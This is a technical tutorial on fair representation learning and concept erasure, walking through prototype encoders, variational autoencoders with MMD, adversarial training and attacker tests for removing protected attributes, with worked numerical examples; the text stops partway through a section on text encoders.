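# From fair representation learning to concept erasure in language models

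## What it means to remove an attribute from a representation

Most machine-learning systems first turn their input, such as a loan application, an X-ray or a sentence, into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and then compute a decision from that vector. The vector usually holds more information than the decision needs. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which researchers recovered patients' demographic data from the vectors of medical-imaging models that had not been trained to predict it. Fair representation learning, a field that dates from 2013, tries to produce vectors from which such attributes cannot be recovered. Later work on language models, known as concept erasure, has a similar aim for properties of all kinds. It tries to make a property impossible to predict from the vector while changing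 the vector as little as possible.

The decision is what helps or harms somebody, but an example from online advertising gives one reason to work on the vector instead. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) discusses a newspaper report on a tracking network that sorted web visitors into 66 market segments, one of them named "White Picket Fences". A credit-card company then used the segment to choose which card to show a visitor. The paper treats the tracking network as a data owner, which society can supervise, and the credit-card company as a vendor, which nobody needs to know or trust. If what the data owner hands over is already fair, nobody has to inspect the vendor's rule. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) turned the data owner's step into something a program learns from data.

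### The terms, and eight people to try them on

An encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns an input, such as a loan application, into a vector. The vector is the representation, written h, so one applicant might have h = (3, 1). The protected attribute, written z, is the property to remove, such as the applicant's ethnic group. (In concept erasure, z is usually called the "concept".) The task label, written y, is what a predictor is meant to predict from h, such as whether the applicant repays the loan.

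Real representations often contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but eight invented applicants with two numbers each are enough to show how the definitions work.

| Group (z) | Representation (h) | Repays (y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | yes |
| A | (1, 1) | yes |
| A | (1, −1) | no |
| A | (−1, −1) | no |
| B | (1, 1) | yes |
| B | (−1, 1) | yes |
| B | (−1, −1) | no |
| B | (−3, −1) | no |

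In group A the first numbers add up to 4 and the second numbers to 0, so the mean is (1, 0). In group B the sums are −4 and 0, so the mean is (−1, 0). The group means therefore differ only in the first number. An applicant repays exactly when the second number is positive, which is true of two of the four people in each group, so y is balanced across the groups. Guessing "group A" whenever the first number is positive, and "group B" otherwise, is right for six of the eight people. No rule that uses only h can do better, because each group has one person at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1).

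Demographic parity requires that positive decisions be equally frequent in all groups. A lender who grants a loan whenever the first number is positive lends to three people in group A and one in group B, which violates parity. A lender who uses the second number instead lends to two people in each group.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a different criterion, equalized odds, which requires the decision to be independent of z among people with the same y. For yes-or-no decisions, this means that true-positive rates and false-positive rates are equal across groups. The lender who decides by the first number also violates this criterion. Both repayers in group A get a loan, but only one of the two in group B does. Among the people who will not repay, one in group A gets a loan and nobody in group B does.

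Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to demographic parity, both of which they traced to Dwork and colleagues. A lender can satisfy it by picking qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, while equalized odds always permits one. The two criteria do not conflict for the eight applicants because repayment is equally common in both groups, which would be lucky in real data. A lender who uses the second number therefore satisfies both criteria without making a mistake.

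The last term is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(h; z) = Σ p(h, z) · log₂ [ p(h, z) / ( p(h) · p(z) ) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of h and z, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Four of the eight applicants have an h that occurs in only one group, so it determines z and provides one bit of information. The other four have an h that occurs in both groups and provides no information about z. Averaging over all eight applicants gives a sum of 0.5 bits.

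### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the ethnicity column from the data doesn't reliably keep ethnicity out of a decision, because other features can usually predict it. Hardt and colleagues call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and dismiss it as ineffective for this reason. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard example, the link between postcode and ethnicity.

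A hypothetical example shows how much of a disparity can remain after a protected attribute is deleted from the data. Suppose a town has two postcodes and two ethnic groups of 100 people each, with 90 members of group A living in the north and 90 members of group B in the south. A bank has approved 60% of applicants from group A and 20% of those from group B, wherever they lived. A model trained on those decisions with only the postcode as input would estimate an approval rate of 56% for the north and 24% for the south. Averaged over the people in each group, that is 52.8% for A and 27.2% for B, so deleting ethnicity reduces the gap from 40 points to about 26.

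Many weak proxies can together reveal a person's group even when no single proxy is strong. Suppose a trait of people's browsing history follows a bell curve in two equally large groups, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Guessing the group from that trait succeeds 54% of the time. Adding up a hundred independent traits of this kind raises the success rate to 84%, and adding up four hundred raises it to about 98%. Dwork and colleagues had this sort of data in mind when they warned that months or years of online activity may reveal group membership even after someone deletes the explicit fields. They cited a study that used the stated preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

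In Britain, the consumer group Citizens Advice raised the concern that people from minority ethnic backgrounds pay £307 more on average for motor insurance. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), investigated by matching data on 6 million policies to official ethnicity figures for local areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents, using a policy's location as a proxy for its holder's ethnicity. This is enough to compare premiums, though it does not reveal any individual driver's ethnicity. *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates* (Croucher, 2025) reports that drivers in some areas with a larger minority population could be paying more, in most cases because claims there cost more. Premiums can differ in this way without an insurer asking about ethnicity. The claims costs also make it harder to justify removing everything correlated with z, since some of it is relevant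 to what the insurer has to predict.

*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) repeats the criticism that leaving out the attribute is generally not sufficient, and adds a second common one, that doing so may make predictions worse for every group. Removing the traces of z from the other features requires knowing z, at least for the people in the training data, so the column that the naive approach discards is still needed.

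### If h is independent of z, so is every decision

The early work relies on the fact that if h is independent of z, any decision computed from h alone is also independent of z, which is demographic parity. Independence means that each value of h has the same frequency in every group. Suppose a rule uses only h to decide who gets a loan. The share of group A that gets a loan is the sum of the shares of group A with each value of h that the rule accepts. Those shares are the same in group B, so the same share of group B gets a loan.

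This holds for any rule, whether it is a threshold or a large neural network, and even if it uses randomness unrelated to z or was designed by someone who wants to discriminate. In terms of mutual information, I(decision; z) cannot exceed I(h; z), because no computation on h can add information about z. So if I(h; z) is zero, I(decision; z) is also zero. Among the eight applicants, the second number alone satisfies the assumption, because 1 and −1 each occur twice in group A and twice in group B, but the full pair does not.

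This guarantee is attractive to the data owner because it covers vendors and purposes that nobody has thought of yet. But it holds only if the vendor uses h alone, so it does not cover a vendor who adds the postcode back alongside h. The independence must also be complete, and equal group averages are not enough. For example, if h is a single number that takes the values −1 and 1 equally often in one group, and −2 and 2 equally often in the other, both averages are zero, but the absolute value of h always identifies the group.

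The guarantee also depends on the population. Parikh and colleagues point out that each group's distribution of h is a mixture of two parts, one from members with a positive y and one from the rest. If positive cases become more common in one group, its mixture shifts, and h may stop being independent of z even if the encoder is unchanged.

Dwork and colleagues also noticed that parity with respect to z can fail to hide other attributes. Suppose z is HIV status, and an advertiser wants to reach people who have AIDS. A mapping can treat HIV-positive and HIV-negative people identically on average and still send the people with AIDS to the advertisement, if it keeps the averages equal by leaving out HIV-positive people who don't have AIDS. They concluded that parity is a poor way to hide sensitive information from advertisers.

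A similar argument gives equalized odds. If h is independent of z among people with the same y, the same reasoning applies within each class of y, so every decision computed from h has equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups. Parikh and colleagues present both versions and say that neither proof is new. They dispute the habit of treating unconditional independence of h and z as the ideal, arguing that it is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness.

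### Seven questions

The argument starts from an h that is already independent of z, and it doesn't show how to obtain one or what else in h to keep. Anyone removing an attribute has to answer seven questions.

1. For what purpose? Dwork and colleagues wanted fair advertising and credit. Pitassi and Zemel (2019), in *Approaches to Fair Classification*, their slides for a university course, list other uses for the same technique, such as removing the traces of the scanner that took a medical image.
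2. With which labels for z? Somebody has to record the group of each training example, and before that to decide what the groups are. Zemel and colleagues assume a yes-or-no attribute to which the system has access. Parikh and colleagues allow attributes with many values, and combinations of attributes.
3. With a trainable or a frozen encoder? One can train the encoder so that it keeps z out of h from the start. Or one can take h from a finished model, leave the model's weights unchanged, and alter h afterwards.
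4. With or without a known task? If y is known, h need keep only what helps to predict it. A data owner who serves many vendors does not know what they will want to predict.
5. Against which classifiers? A linear classifier multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. It cannot fully separate the groups at −1 and 1 from those at −2 and 2, while a slightly more flexible classifier does so without error.
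6. Preserving what? The candidates are information about y, information about the whole input, and h itself with as little change as possible. Cerrato and colleagues write the first option as an optimization problem: make I(h; z) as small as possible while I(h; y) stays above a chosen floor.
7. Checked how? Cerrato and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. One measures whether the final decisions are fair. In the other, somebody trains a fresh classifier on the finished h and sees whether it can predict z. If it fails, z may be gone, or the classifier may have been too weak to find it.

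The definition of removal has several parts, and they seldom all changed at once. In 2015, Louizos and colleagues replaced a small set of discrete categories with continuous vectors, using a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes each input as a probability distribution. The same year, Edwards and Storkey trained the encoder against an adversary, a classifier that learns to predict the attribute z from the representation h while the encoder learns to defeat it. Both still defined fairness as demographic parity, as Pitassi and Zemel note. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) kept the adversary but based its objective on the chosen fairness criterion. By 2023, LEACE, a method for computing the smallest linear change that removes a concept, worked on a frozen h, needed no task label and guaranteed removal only against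 linear classifiers.

The main works on fair representations, with LEACE beside them for orientation, appeared in this order (the years are those of the first public version, except for the last work, which replaces a preprint of 2023):

| Year | Work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Dwork and colleagues | Separates data owner from vendor; places fairness in the mapping between them |
| 2013 | Zemel and colleagues | Learn the fair representation from data |
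| 2015 | Louizos and colleagues | Continuous representations from a variational autoencoder |
| 2015 | Edwards and Storkey | Encoder trained against an adversary |
| 2016 | Hardt and colleagues | Define equalized odds |
| 2018 | Madras and colleagues | Match the adversary's objective to the fairness criterion |
| 2023 | LEACE | Smallest linear change to a frozen representation |
| 2024 | Cerrato and colleagues | Review and large-scale retest of fair representation learning |
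| 2026 | Parikh and colleagues | Relate two kinds of independence to two fairness criteria |

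## Training an encoder to hide a protected attribute

Someone has to produce an h that is independent of z before any vendor can use it. Zemel, Dwork and their colleagues gave this job to an impartial party, perhaps a regulator.

The framework of Dwork and colleagues requires people who are similar with respect to the task to receive similar representations, so somebody has to supply a function that measures how similar any two people are. Zemel and colleagues remark that this shifts part of the problem of fair classification into finding a fair distance function. The framework also works out representations only for a given set of people and has no procedure for anyone outside that set. To address both problems, Zemel and colleagues learn an encoder from data, together with a restricted form of the distance function. The finished encoder is a formula that its owner can apply to anybody.

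### One loss with three terms

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, wrote down a loss (a number that training tries to make small) that fits most of the methods of this period:

L = α · C(x, h) + β · D(z, h) + γ · E(y, h)

Here x is the input, C is the error in reconstructing x from h, D measures how strongly h depends on z, and E is the error in predicting y from h. Whoever trains the encoder chooses the three weights.

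Training on D alone can produce a useless encoder that hides z perfectly by giving everybody the same h. The other two terms rule this out. An owner who does not know what vendors will want to predict can set γ to zero and rely on reconstruction, while an owner who cares about only one task can set α to zero. Since y appears only in E, data from people whose y is unknown can still contribute to the other two terms.

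Edwards and Storkey used the same loss to remove text from photographs of faces. Here z records whether a picture contains text, there is no y, and h is the reconstructed picture. They overlaid text on half of the training photographs and never showed the model the same face with and without it. The results looked plausible, though zooming in revealed flaws.

The methods differ mainly in their choice of D. Researchers tried comparing the groups' averages, comparing their whole distributions, and training a classifier to tell the groups apart.

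### Prototypes

The encoder of Zemel and colleagues describes each person by their resemblance to K typical people, called prototypes. Each prototype is a point v_k in the same space as the inputs, and training moves these points around. The k-th number in h is the probability of assigning the person to prototype k:

h_k = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

Because d is a distance, nearby prototypes get most of the probability. The K probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the input is a single number, two prototypes lie at 0 and 2, and d is the squared difference. A person with x = 0.5 is at distance 0.25 from the first prototype and 2.25 from the second, which gives h = (0.88, 0.12).

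Write m_k(A) for the average of h_k over group A, and m_k(B) for the average over group B. The three terms of the loss are then:

D = Σ_k | m_k(A) − m_k(B) |

C = Σ (x − x̂)², with x̂ = Σ_k h_k · v_k

E = Σ [ −y · log ŷ − (1 − y) · log(1 − ŷ) ], with ŷ = Σ_k h_k · w_k

The sums in C and E run over the people in the training data. The reconstruction x̂ is a weighted average of the prototypes. For the person at 0.5 it is 0.88 × 0 + 0.12 × 2 = 0.24, so some detail is lost. Each prototype also has a score w_k between 0 and 1, which training adjusts too, and the prediction ŷ is a weighted average of these scores.

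D is defined only in terms of h, but it is also connected to decisions. The average decision in group A is the average of Σ_k h_k · w_k over its members, which equals Σ_k m_k(A) · w_k because the scores w_k are the same for everybody. Likewise, the average decision in group B is Σ_k m_k(B) · w_k. So if the groups have equal average assignments, they have equal average decisions, whatever the scores are.

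For example, suppose the average assignments are (0.6, 0.4) in group A and (0.5, 0.5) in group B, and the scores are 0.9 and 0.2. Group A then gets positive decisions at a rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and group B at a rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the gap in decisions cannot exceed half of D. Here D is 0.2, so the limit is 0.1, which a lender would reach with scores of 1 and 0.

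The proof assumes that the vendor's decision rate is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that D compares only averages, so information about z can still get through. Suppose half of group A has h = (1, 0), the other half has h = (0, 1), and everyone in group B has h = (0.5, 0.5). The averages agree and D is zero, yet h reveals everyone's group. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.2, half of group A scores 0.9, the other half scores 0.2, and everyone in group B scores 0.55. The average score is 0.55 in both groups, as the proof guarantees, but a lender who grants a loan whenever the score is above 0.5 lends to everyone in group B and only half of group A.

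The owner could avoid this by drawing one prototype at random for each person, using the probabilities in h, and passing on only its number. When D is zero, that number is independent of z. Zemel and colleagues relied on this random draw when they argued that a small D implies little mutual information, but they passed on the probabilities in their test with a second task.

They also let the distance function weight the input features differently for each group, so the encoder uses the protected attribute z to help hide it. In their example, good economics grades predict success at university in one community, while success in sport predicts it in another.

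Their best-known test used Adult, a dataset of 45,222 people from the US census, with gender as z and an income above $50,000 as y. Men's and women's average assignments to any prototype differed by at most 0.0027. With ten prototypes, D would be at most 0.027, and average scores would differ by at most 0.0135. On Adult and two other datasets, on credit and hospital stays, they report very small gaps in decisions and fairly high accuracy.

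To imitate a vendor with a different purpose, they removed age from the inputs, trained the encoder on income as before, and then trained a linear predictor of age on the resulting representation h. Its accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a linear predictor trained on the original inputs, and the gap between men and women was more than 97% smaller. This is a good tradeoff, but the proof already covers vendors that use linear predictors.

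### Matching whole distributions

Louizos and colleagues dropped the prototypes and let h be a vector of arbitrary numbers. Their starting point was the variational autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder, a second network that reconstructs x from h. In the variational kind, the encoder outputs a bell curve for each number in h and then draws the number from that curve. Louizos and colleagues gave the decoder z as well as h, and trained both networks to make this quantity large:

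average of log p(x | h, z) − KL( q(h | x, z) ‖ p(h) )

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the person's curves q(h | x, z) are from a standard bell curve p(h), which is the same for both groups. Any information in h makes the second part larger, so it is worth keeping only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the increase. Information about z can't improve the reconstruction, because the decoder already has z.

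This discourages h from carrying z but does not prevent it. Louizos and colleagues also wanted h to predict y, so they added y to the model and trained a classifier for it. If one group repays loans more often than the other, an h that predicts repayment also says something about the group. They therefore subtracted a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which plays the part of D:

MMD = ‖ average of ψ(h) in group A − average of ψ(h) in group B ‖²

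The function ψ turns h into a list of features. If ψ(h) is h, the penalty compares the groups' average representations. Adding the square of each entry of h to the list makes it compare spreads as well. A kernel k, which measures the similarity of two representations, lets the penalty compare infinitely many features without listing them. The MMD then equals the average similarity within group A plus the average within group B, minus twice the average between the groups.

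In the earlier example, one group is at −1 and 1 and the other is at −2 and 2. With the similarity k(h, h′) = exp(−(h − h′)²), the average similarity is 0.509 within the narrower group, 0.500 within the wider one and 0.184 between them. The MMD is 0.509 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.184 = 0.641, so the penalty is positive even though both groups have a mean of 0. With this kind of kernel and unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In training, Louizos and colleagues computed it on batches of 100 people and approximated the kernel with 500 random features, so a small penalty suggests that the distributions are similar but does not prove it.

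They then trained two new classifiers to predict z from the finished h: logistic regression, which is linear, and a random forest, which is nonlinear and combines many decision trees. On Adult, the prototype method had the highest accuracy for income and the smallest gap in decisions, but the random forest could still predict z from the method's h. Neither the linear classifier's results nor the decision gap had revealed this, which fits the criticism that the method matches only averages. The variational autoencoder with the MMD penalty removed z more effectively and kept most of the accuracy. On the hospital data, however, the random forest could still predict z from the autoencoder's h better than chance.

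Even after a successful run, h can retain a good deal of information about z. In a test on photographs of 38 people, z was the direction of the light, with five values, and y was the person's identity. Accuracy in predicting z fell from about 95% to 44% with a random forest and from 96% to 57% with logistic regression, while accuracy in predicting y rose from 78% to 85%. Removing information about the light helped because lighting is only a distraction when recognizing a face. But both classifiers still predicted the light much better than guessing, which would succeed 20% of the time if the five directions were equally common.

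### From domain adaptation to an adversary

Edwards and Storkey worked on the problem at the same time and saw the MMD penalty as an alternative to their own measure, D, which was how well an adversary succeeded. They traced the use of an adversary to predictability minimization, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1991 and which did not involve a protected attribute. Schmidhuber wanted a representation made of independent binary values, so his adversary tried to predict each value from the others. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to generate data using an adversary that tried to tell generated examples from real ones.

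Edwards and Storkey, however, named a method of domain adaptation as their direct inspiration. Domain adaptation means using a classifier on data that differ from its training data. For instance, a company may have labelled reviews of books and want to classify unlabelled reviews of kitchen appliances. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained an encoder to produce an h that predicts the label but not the domain, which takes the place of z. They trained a second classifier to predict the domain from h, and trained the encoder to do well at the original task while making this second classifier less accurate.

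Let θ stand for the weights of the encoder, ω for those of the task predictor and φ for those of the adversary. E is again the task error, J is the adversary's error in predicting z, μ is the size of a training step, and λ sets the importance of hiding z. The updates are:

θ ← θ − μ · ( ∂E/∂θ − λ · ∂J/∂θ )

ω ← ω − μ · ∂E/∂ω

φ ← φ − μ · ∂J/∂φ

A derivative such as ∂J/∂θ gives the direction in which a change in θ raises J fastest. Ordinary training steps in the opposite direction to reduce error, and the predictor and the adversary are both trained this way. The encoder is also trained to reduce E, but the minus sign before λ makes it step in the direction that raises J. With a plus sign, the encoder would make the domains easier for the adversary to tell apart.

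Ganin and Lempitsky reversed the sign of the adversary's gradient by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves h unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. This let standard software train all three parts together.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) bases the method on a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. The theorem bounds a classifier's error on the new domain by the sum of its error on the old one, a measure of how well classifiers can tell the domains apart, and further terms. One of those terms is small only if a single classifier can work well on both domains. Hiding the domain is therefore meant to improve predictions, whereas in fair representation learning hiding z is the goal, and accuracy often falls because z and y are related.

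### The minimax objective and its bound

Edwards and Storkey put gender or race in the place of the domain. Let Adv(h) be the adversary's estimate of the probability that z = 1. Their measure of dependence is:

D = average of [ z · log Adv(h) + (1 − z) · log(1 − Adv(h)) ]

This is the adversary's usual error with the sign reversed. If the groups are equally large and the adversary always gives the correct group a probability of 0.9, D is log 0.9, or about −0.11. If it can do no better than 0.5, D is log 0.5, or about −0.69. The adversary raises D and the encoder lowers it, so the whole problem is:

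min over θ, max over φ: α · C + β · D + γ · E

In their notation, θ covers the encoder, the decoder and the task predictor. Finding the best adversary anew for every small change to the encoder would take far too long, so Edwards and Storkey alternated. After one batch of data, they changed only the adversary:

φ ← φ + μ · β · ∂D/∂φ

After the next batch, they changed everything else:

θ ← θ − μ · ( α · ∂C/∂θ + β · ∂D/∂θ + γ · ∂E/∂θ )

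The paper's pseudo-code swaps θ and φ, but the equations make the intention clear. The paper gives no proof that the procedure converges.

What they did prove is a limit on how unfair a vendor can be. The limit uses the measure from the theory of domain adaptation, called the H-divergence. H is a family of yes-or-no rules that use h, such as all linear classifiers, and the divergence is twice the largest gap that any of them produces:

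d_H = 2 · max over rules in H of | share of group A accepted − share of group B accepted |

If a lender's rule belongs to H, it is one of the candidates in this search, so its gap is at most d_H / 2. Among the eight applicants from the first section, the lender who decides by the first number has a gap of 0.5, the largest possible. So d_H is 1, and no other lender who uses only h can have a larger gap.

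The limit holds only if the vendor's rule belongs to the adversary's family and the adversary finds the best rule in that family. An adversary that tries only linear rules therefore gives no protection from a vendor with a neural network. For domain adaptation, Ganin and colleagues similarly require the adversary's family to include every rule that the task predictor could learn. Training only approximates the best rule, and if the adversary misses a rule that separates the groups, the owner will think h is safer than it is.

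### Too strong and too weak

Edwards and Storkey found that the main difficulty was balancing the encoder and the adversary. The adversary's derivatives give the encoder only a weak signal if the adversary is too good, and are uninformative if it is too poor.

The eight applicants show how both can happen. Suppose the encoder multiplies everyone's first number by a factor a, which starts at 1. The adversary multiplies the result by a weight w and uses the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), to convert the product to a probability of belonging to group A. Setting a to zero would make the groups indistinguishable to this adversary. With w = 0.5, the derivative of D with respect to a is about 0.085, so the encoder lowers a toward zero. With w = −0.5, the adversary's predictions are reversed and the derivative is about −0.41, so the encoder raises a, moving it away from zero.

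The best weight for a = 1 is about 0.95. The derivative there is zero, so the encoder gets no training signal even though z is as easy to predict as it can be. If the encoder halves a, the best adversary doubles w and predicts z as well as before. Only a = 0 removes the information, but the derivatives do not point there once the adversary has reached its best weight. The encoder therefore learns from an adversary that predicts z well but is still slightly short of that weight.

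The encoder in this example can also appear to hide z without doing so. If a shrinks to 0.01 and the adversary adjusts slowly, D falls almost to the level of guessing. A new classifier with a large weight would still recover z as easily as from the original data.

Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%. This sometimes improved the results. They left the instability of adversarial training to future work.

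### Results on Adult and Diabetes

For their main experiment, Edwards and Storkey compared the adversarial method with the prototype method on Adult and on Diabetes, a set of about 100,000 US hospital records. On Adult, z was gender and y was income. On Diabetes, z was whether the patient was recorded as Caucasian, and y was whether the patient would return to hospital. The task predictor was a logistic regression on h, while the adversary had one to three hidden layers, which made it more flexible than the predictor.

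For each method, they trained 100 models with random settings, including the weights β and γ. They then chose the model with the highest value of accuracy − t · gap on held-out data, where the gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions. They varied t from 0, where only accuracy counts, to 3, where one point of gap is as bad as losing three points of accuracy. They repeated the comparison on five random splits of each dataset.

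The adversarial method outperformed the prototype method for every value of t on both datasets. The difference was statistically significant for most values on Adult, and up to about t = 2 on Diabetes. Raising β relative to γ reduced the gap, but only up to a point. The prototype method often got stuck during training and needed many attempts to give good results.

The comparison used only five splits and measured only the decisions of one linear predictor. It gives no figure for how well a new classifier could predict z from the finished h, the test that the prototypes had failed on Adult. Cerrato and colleagues retested methods of this kind on a large scale in 2024.

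### An adversary for each definition of fairness

Edwards and Storkey aimed at demographic parity. Madras and colleagues, in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, kept the same architecture but changed D to suit the owner's chosen definition of fairness. They imagined an indifferent vendor, who wants accurate predictions and doesn't care about fairness, and an adversarial vendor, who wants to discriminate. During training, the task predictor stands in for the indifferent vendor and the adversary for the adversarial one. If a vendor who tries to discriminate can achieve only a small gap, an indifferent one will not exceed it.

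For demographic parity, with Adv(h) as the estimated probability of group B, their measure is:

D = average of (1 − Adv(h)) in group A + average of Adv(h) in group B − 1

D is 0 for an adversary that gives everyone the same estimate and 1 for one that is always right. Suppose a lender accepts group B at a higher rate than group A. An adversary that answers "B" whenever the lender accepts someone, and "A" otherwise, has a D equal to the lender's gap. If the lender favors group A, the adversary gives the opposite answers. The best adversary's D is at least as large, so it is an upper limit on the gap of every lender who uses h.

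For equalized odds, the adversary also sees y, and D is the same measure computed separately for people with a positive y and people with a negative y, then added together. By the same argument, D limits the difference in false-positive rates plus the difference in false-negative rates. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that compares error rates for only one value of y, so the owner keeps only the term for that value.

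Madras and colleagues averaged within each group because the logarithmic error of Edwards and Storkey averages over the whole population, so a small group has little influence on it. They illustrate this with an h that is either 0 or 1:

| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 92% | 3% |
| h = 1 | 3% | 2% |

An adversary that minimizes log loss estimates the probability that a person belongs to the minority at about 3% when h is 0 and 40% when h is 1. Both estimates are below one half, so if the adversary has to make a yes-or-no prediction, it always predicts "majority" and detects no gap. But a lender who accepts people with h = 1 accepts 40% of the minority and about 3% of the majority. The measure that averages within groups captures this full gap of 0.368.

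The example shows a difference in emphasis, but the logarithmic error is still useful. In *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019) proved that an encoder facing the best possible adversary scored by this error effectively minimizes the mutual information I(h; z). In the example, the mutual information is about 0.046 bits, so the encoder would still have something to reduce. But this is small for a gap of 37 percentage points, and an owner who stops training when the penalty looks small could leave a small group badly exposed.

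An encoder can also be trained without an adversary, by penalizing mutual information directly. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) describes one such method, whose developers found adversarial training unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive.

To test their measures on Adult as an owner would use them, Madras and colleagues trained the encoder, froze it, and then trained a new classifier on its output with no fairness constraint. When they required a small gap, the version of D designed for a given criterion tended to give the best accuracy on that criterion. For demographic parity, it also did better than the logarithmic error. At larger gaps the advantage was uneven, which they attributed to unstable adversarial training.

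### Vendors with new tasks

A frozen encoder is most useful if it also limits how unfair vendors' classifiers can be on tasks the owner never saw. Madras and colleagues tested this on the health records of over 60,000 patients, with z recording whether a patient was above or below 70. They trained the encoder for equalized odds with respect to an index of mortality risk. They then trained new classifiers on its output for ten other tasks, each predicting whether a patient had filed an insurance claim for a particular group of conditions. They gave reconstruction full weight because an encoder trained only on the original task would discard information the new tasks need.

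Their encoder gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks. On average, the difference in error rates between the age groups was about 20% smaller than for a classifier trained on the original data, with a small loss of accuracy. The difference fell from 0.419 to 0.199 on one task, but only from 0.020 to 0.019 on another. For comparison, they trained a network to make fair decisions on the original task and reused its internal vectors for the new tasks. Predictions from these vectors were on average no fairer than predictions from the vectors of an unconstrained network. Using an adversary that saw only the decisions and the true labels did not help much either. Making the decisions fair had left information about age in h, so the next classifier could still use it.

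The theory does not guarantee the results on the new tasks. Equalized odds is defined for a particular label y, so a representation h that satisfies it for the risk of death may violate it for an insurance claim. Kairouz and colleagues make the same point when they limit their guarantee for unknown tasks to demographic parity.

Finally, Madras and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the age group from the finished h. It was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% when the encoder had not been trained to hide age. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 74% of the time. A second encoder, whose adversary received only decisions and labels, had an MMD between the age groups almost as small as the first encoder's (3.4 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 2.7 × 10⁻⁵). But the new network predicted age from the second encoder's h with 78.7% accuracy, the same as when the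 encoder had not been trained to hide age.

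## Removing author attributes from text and testing the result

Deleting the gender column from the Adult dataset removes the most direct record of gender, but a tweet has no such column. Its spelling, slang, grammar and subject all reveal something about its author. A classifier needs many of the same words to interpret the tweet, so we can't remove the dialect from "Naw im cool" and leave the rest intact.

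In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed that an ordinary text encoder picks up demographic information about authors. They used DeepMoji, an encoder that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to choose the best of 64 emojis for a sentence. Classifiers trained only on DeepMoji's vectors predicted authors' race with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age group with 67.1%, on data where guessing would be right half the time.

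### Hiding the author from an eavesdropper

Researchers had already used adversaries on text to remove traces of its language or domain. In *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) used the adversary of Ganin and colleagues to hide the gender, age and location of a text's author. One motive was privacy. A phone might send h to a server instead of the text, and someone who intercepts h should not learn about the author. They also expected a model that ignores such traits to work better on text by people unlike those who wrote its training data.

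Their privacy test used English reviews from the website Trustpilot, with the rating as y and one adversary for each attribute. Hiding location reduced the adversary's accuracy from 53.4% to 22.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. For gender, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.9%, close to the 62.3% from always guessing the larger group. Age was harder to hide. The encoder predicted ratings about as well as before. In a separate test, adversarial training raised a part-of-speech tagger's average accuracy on African-American English from 71.7% to 77.0%.

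These privacy figures are the scores of the adversaries that the encoder was trained to defeat. Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, objected that this risks overestimating privacy. They froze the trained encoder, computed h for each text, and trained a new classifier to act as the eavesdropper.

By this test, their own adversarial defence achieved little on Trustpilot reviews. Without the defence, the eavesdropper's average accuracy for gender and age was less than five percentage points above guessing, and the defence lowered it by at most one point in any of five countries. The defence worked better on one collection of news articles, where the eavesdropper looked for the names of frequently mentioned people, but accuracy in predicting an article's topic fell from 76.5% to 62.0%. Coavoux and colleagues attributed the drop to a strong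 correlation between names and topics.

### The attacker test

Elazar and Goldberg made the same objection to Li and colleagues in the same year as Coavoux and colleagues, apparently independently, since neither paper cites the other. Louizos and colleagues had already trained a new classifier on a finished h in 2015. Elazar and Goldberg added a direct comparison between the adversary and a new classifier of identical design, which they called the attacker.

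Elazar and Goldberg also introduced the terms "leaked" and "guarded". The attribute z has leaked if someone can train a classifier to predict z from h with better than chance accuracy, and it is guarded if nobody can. Because they didn't specify a family of classifiers, their definition covers every possible classifier, and no experiment can test them all. Later work on concept erasure also uses "guarded" but states which family of classifiers the claim covers.

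No public dataset on loans or hiring had the necessary labels, so the experiments used tweets and two harmless tasks. In the sentiment task, the encoder had to predict whether the emojis removed from a tweet were positive or negative. In the mention task, it had to predict whether the tweet had mentioned another user.

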